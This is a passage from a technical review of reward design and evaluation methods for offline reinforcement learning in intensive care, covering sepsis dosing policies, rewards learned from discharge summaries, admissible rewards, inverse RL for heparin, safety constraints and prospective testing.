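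The weights can have a large effect. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) tested this in a simple sepsis simulator. When the weight on intermediate rewards was raised from 0.1 to 1, the return of an ordinary Q-learning policy, measured on discharge and death alone, fell from 2 to −8, worse than training without those rewards. But varying the weights cannot reveal that a component has the wrong form. The lactate cycle, for example, produces a gain at any positive weight.

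*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes comparing how a reward ranks whole trajectories with how an expert ranks them. It calls the measure of agreement the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and tests whether the coefficient helps people choose between two rewards in a small artificial world. For hospital stays, the expert would need to compare patients who started in a similar condition. Otherwise the rankings would mostly reflect how ill the patients were at the start, and even exact shaping could change the reward's ranking, because it subtracts a different Φ(s₀) from each patient's return.

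Zhao also recommends evaluating each policy with at least two families of methods, such as importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, and reporting any disagreement between them as a finding. The report should include the effective sample size and the share of decisions that lack reliable support in the data. Using two families is not always possible. The stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, had to rule out importance sampling because the effective sample size was too small.

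### Reading the predictions for individual patients

A clinician reviewing a single case can quickly notice mistakes that averages hide. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions, and used its model to simulate how patients would fare under its policy. They looked for patients who would get far more aggressive treatment than usual or whose predicted outcome was much better than the real one. They then compared the simulated courses with the medical notes.

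One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors were removing fluid with diuretics, but the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor. Clinicians had given that combination only six times in patients grouped into the same state, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, 13 died. The model therefore rated the rare treatment higher.

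This pattern was common. In the 100 states where clinicians had chosen the policy's treatment least often, they had given that treatment an average of 6.4 times. The usual treatment in 99 of those states included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87.

The model predicted 90-day survival in all five simulations of the other patient, who died of lung cancer and pneumonia. Several of the simulated stays also ended implausibly early, which led Ji and colleagues to a broader problem. In 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

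They trace part of this to how the original team attached the reward. The records stop after 20 steps at most, and the processing then moves each remaining patient straight to survival or death at 90 days. The model doesn't include the step number, so it gives a patient in critical condition some chance of leaving immediately, even at the start of a stay. The AI Clinician's reward is based only on survival, so none of the formula checks would have found this.

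Trajectory inspection needs a model that can simulate patients, and its results depend on which patients the team reads about. Clinicians are good at recognising impossible predictions, but they may reject an unfamiliar treatment that is better.

A counterfactual audit changes one measurement, such as lactate, and checks how the recommended dose responds, without simulating the patient's future. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* used this method, with changes based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, and found that MedDT lowered vasopressors as lactate rose. A second model, which combined conservative Q-learning with extra safeguards on its actions, responded consistently with normal physiology.

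An audit tests whether a policy agrees with guidelines, which is weaker evidence than showing that it benefits patients. Raising lactate while holding everything else fixed may also produce a patient state that could not occur. And a policy could correctly raise the vasopressor dose when lactate is high but still choose treatments that lead to the slow recoveries that the 2017 reward favours.

### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

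Doctors already write a summary of each patient's stay. In April 2026, Tan and colleagues used these summaries to learn a reward, in a method called Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR). A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores each stay from 1 to 5 based on its summary. Scores of 1 and 2 are for deaths, 3 is for survival with severe lasting harm, and 5 is for a good recovery. The model also rates how much information each summary contains about sepsis treatment.

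A neural network then learns a reward for each combination of patient state and dose. Its training goal is that stays with higher scores should have higher total rewards. If R is the total reward for a stay, the basic model for the chance that stay i is better than stay j is

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)].

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the first stay is better. Pairs get more weight when their scores are further apart and their summaries are more informative about sepsis.

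The language model scores the summaries about as reliably as clinicians do. Three clinicians scored 150 of them, and any two gave exactly the same score 73.6% of the time on average. The language model's score matched a clinician's 72.2% of the time. Shuffling the scores among patients before learning the reward almost eliminated the reward's correlation with clinical outcomes, so the reward captures information from the summaries.

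Whether it leads to better treatment is less clear. Tan and colleagues trained every policy on MIMIC-IV with the same version of conservative Q-learning, changing only the reward. The full cohort had 25,370 stays. They measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the policy's recommendations and related this distance to outcomes. The table shows the change in outcome for each standard deviation increase in distance, adjusted for age, SOFA score and other baseline measures. NEWS2 is an early warning score based mainly on vital signs.

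| Reward | Hospital death (log-odds) | Days without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | +0.48 | −0.84 | +7.79 |
| Survival only | +0.50 | −0.62 | +5.12 |
| SOFA and lactate | +0.50 | −0.64 | +5.35 |
| NEWS2 | +0.31 | −0.49 | +6.46 |
| Random policy | −0.01 | +0.21 | −4.17 |

Patients whose treatment was further from the CN-PR policy spent more time on organ support. But the last row suggests a problem with the method, because patients whose treatment was further from *random* recommendations did better. Their shock ended about four hours sooner, a statistically significant association. This is probably because random doses fall in the middle of the scale on average, so patients who needed little treatment end up far from them. A policy that usually recommends low doses would produce the opposite association, because heavily treated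 patients are far from it and are usually sicker. The baseline adjustment cannot remove this effect if patients deteriorate later. CN-PR's advantage may therefore mostly reflect its tendency to recommend low doses.

The external validation has the same weakness. Tan and colleagues applied a version of the reward to 4,404 Dutch patients without retraining it. Its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the survival reward. They retrained the policies on the Dutch data, so the validation tests whether the reward transfers to another hospital, not whether a trained policy does.

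CN-PR removes the need to choose weights by hand and can distinguish a good recovery from survival with severe disability, but it introduces other errors. The summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the doses come from a window of at most 72 hours, so the reward can attribute something that happened two weeks later to early fluids. The instructions to the language model rank a sudden early death below a prolonged or expected one, which may reward delaying a death. They also list poor health before admission as a reason for a score of 2, so the score partly measures how ill the patient already was.

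The final processing creates a smaller problem. Tan and colleagues pass each step's reward through a hyperbolic tangent, which preserves the ranking of individual steps but can change the ranking of whole stays by total reward. For example, a stay with rewards of 3, −1 and −1 totals 1, and a stay with three rewards of 0.2 totals 0.6. After a plain hyperbolic tangent, the totals are −0.53 and 0.59, so the second stay ranks higher.

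### Using proxies only to rule treatments out

Shirali and colleagues think SOFA and lactate are too unreliable for choosing a dose but may be good enough for ruling some doses out. Their algorithm learns separate values for 90-day survival and for changes in SOFA and lactate over one and two steps. In each state, it draws many random sets of weights for these rewards, picks a treatment that looks good under each set, and drops the treatments it never picks. A second round of Q-learning then chooses among the remaining treatments using survival alone.

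The test used 20,912 stays from MIMIC-III and the usual 25 treatments. The value is a weighted importance sampling estimate on a scale from −100 to 100, with the standard error over ten training runs.

| Pruning | Treatments left | Clinicians' choices kept | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

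Clinicians scored 51.9, and the best policy from conservative Q-learning without pruning scored 35 ± 21. Only strict pruning scored higher than the clinicians, and by less than one standard error. It also removed about half of the treatments that clinicians gave, which is a lot to discard based on measurements that the method treats as unreliable. The simulator results are more convincing because the pruned policies' true returns stayed similar when the weights on the intermediate rewards changed.

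Pruning stops an algorithm from trading survival for a lower SOFA score among the treatments that remain, but it cannot recover a good treatment that it has already removed. Because of the dose trap in SOFA, that could include a vasopressor the patient needs. Shirali and colleagues found that pruning mostly removed extreme doses and combinations they call incoherent, such as little fluid with a high vasopressor dose. The AI Clinician's recommendations differed from usual care in roughly that direction, so pruning may settle a disputed clinical question before survival has any influence.

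### Rewards that the records can evaluate

*Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) limits the choice of reward functions to those whose policies can be assessed from the available data. The task is deciding when to take patients off a ventilator, and the reward combines penalties for long ventilation, for reinserting the breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. A set of weights on these penalties is admissible if the learned policy's value is within a chosen range of the clinicians' value and the lower confidence bound on the learned policy's value is not too far below the estimate. If a designer's weights fail, an algorithm looks for the nearest ones that pass.

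The data came from 6,883 intensive care admissions, of which 3,883 were used for testing. The adjusted weights in the table are in the order listed above.

| What the designer penalises | Effective sample size before adjustment | Effective sample size after adjustment | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only long ventilation | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Only reinserting the tube | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
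| Only abnormal vital signs | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

The adjustment helps most when the designer penalises only long ventilation, but even then the effective sample size is 13, which is far too small to judge a policy. The adjustment can also turn a penalty into a small bonus, as in the third row, where the weight on reinserting the breathing tube becomes negative. Requiring penalties to stay penalties would prevent this.

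This method removes rewards that push a policy far outside the data, but it also builds current practice into the goal. The admissible weights mostly favoured caution about taking patients off the ventilator, even though Prasad and colleagues say that clinicians tend to wait too long. All the patients also left hospital successfully, so the data contain no deaths that might show how harmful a bad decision can be.

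### Inferring the reward from clinicians' doses

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *OMG-RL* (Lim and Lee, 2024) applies it to dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Clinicians adjust the dose using a clotting time called aPTT, which they usually try to keep between 60 and 100 seconds. One network learns a reward that is high for real hospital stays and low for stays simulated under the current policy. The policy then trains to increase that reward, and the two steps repeat.

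As training went on, the policy also scored better on a hand-written reward for keeping aPTT in range. A policy trained on the hand-written reward scored about the same under the learned reward. This suggests that the method recovered much of what clinicians aim for, but all the scores come from a patient model that Lim and Lee fitted to the same database. The patient's state leaves out aPTT and the previous heparin dose, so the policy chooses doses without the measurement clinicians rely on most. The policy's total reward peaked when the method learned from 500 patients and fell when it learned from 1,500. Lim and Lee suggest that this may be because the quality of the recorded treatment varies.

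Inverse learning spares the designer from choosing targets and weights, but it assumes that clinicians' decisions were close to right. If they habitually give too much of a drug, the learned reward will favour excessive doses. Even optimal behaviour is not enough to distinguish a reward from the same reward with potential-based shaping added, because the theorem shows that both have the same best policy. The learned reward at a single step may therefore be a poor guide to what clinicians value at that moment, even if the policy as a whole imitates them well.

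### Constraints in place of penalties

An example illustrates Zhao's objection to enforcing clinical prohibitions with penalties. Suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a 10-point penalty for breaking a safety rule. The algorithm will break the rule whenever the estimated gain in survival exceeds 5 percentage points, and that estimate may be too high for a rarely used dose. Removing forbidden actions from the algorithm's options, as den Hengst and colleagues did with their ventilation filters, works regardless of the actions' estimated value.

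Limits on a patient's condition are harder to enforce because no one controls lactate directly. One option is to choose the policy with the highest return among those whose average safety cost stays below a limit. A Lagrangian method does this by maximising

return − λ × (cost − limit),

raising λ while the cost is too high and lowering it otherwise. The designer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the penalty weight. In MedGym, Wang and colleagues track lactate separately as a safety measure instead of adding it to the SOFA reward, and they include Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms for comparison.

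Constraints replace the implicit weighting of safety against benefit with a threshold, which can also be wrong. For example, a ban on large fluid doses would block them for a patient who is bleeding heavily. A limit on the average can hide a rare but severe violation, so Zhao suggests additional limits on individual actions. With fixed records, the team also has to estimate the new policy's safety, and that estimate has the same weaknesses as an estimate of patient survival under the policy.

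### Tests on patients

A prospective study could reveal faults that none of these methods can find in old records. Zhao describes a gradual approach in which a hospital first runs the policy silently, then shows its advice to some clinicians, and eventually compares outcomes in a controlled study. Zhao's review, which covers the literature through 2025, found few prospective evaluations. Mobile health studies randomise more often, but they frequently measure short-term behaviour instead of lasting health.

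VentPilot, a system for choosing ventilator settings, learns from recorded stays and from intensivists' preferences. By October 2026, its developers had used data from 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). After weighting, patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. These differences are large, but the study was retrospective and did not assign anyone to treatment guided by VentPilot. Patients who are easier to ventilate may receive settings closer to its advice, as may have happened with CN-PR's low doses.

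A trial would also have to measure something other than the reward used in training, or a policy that exploits the reward would appear to succeed. It would test the clinicians as well as the algorithm, because clinicians decide whether to follow the advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, in which 228 critical care physicians made decisions about six written cases. The AI information moved their decisions towards the AI's advice but did not significantly affect the quality of those decisions. The physicians corrected poor advice more easily when the system presented it directly and with fewer options.
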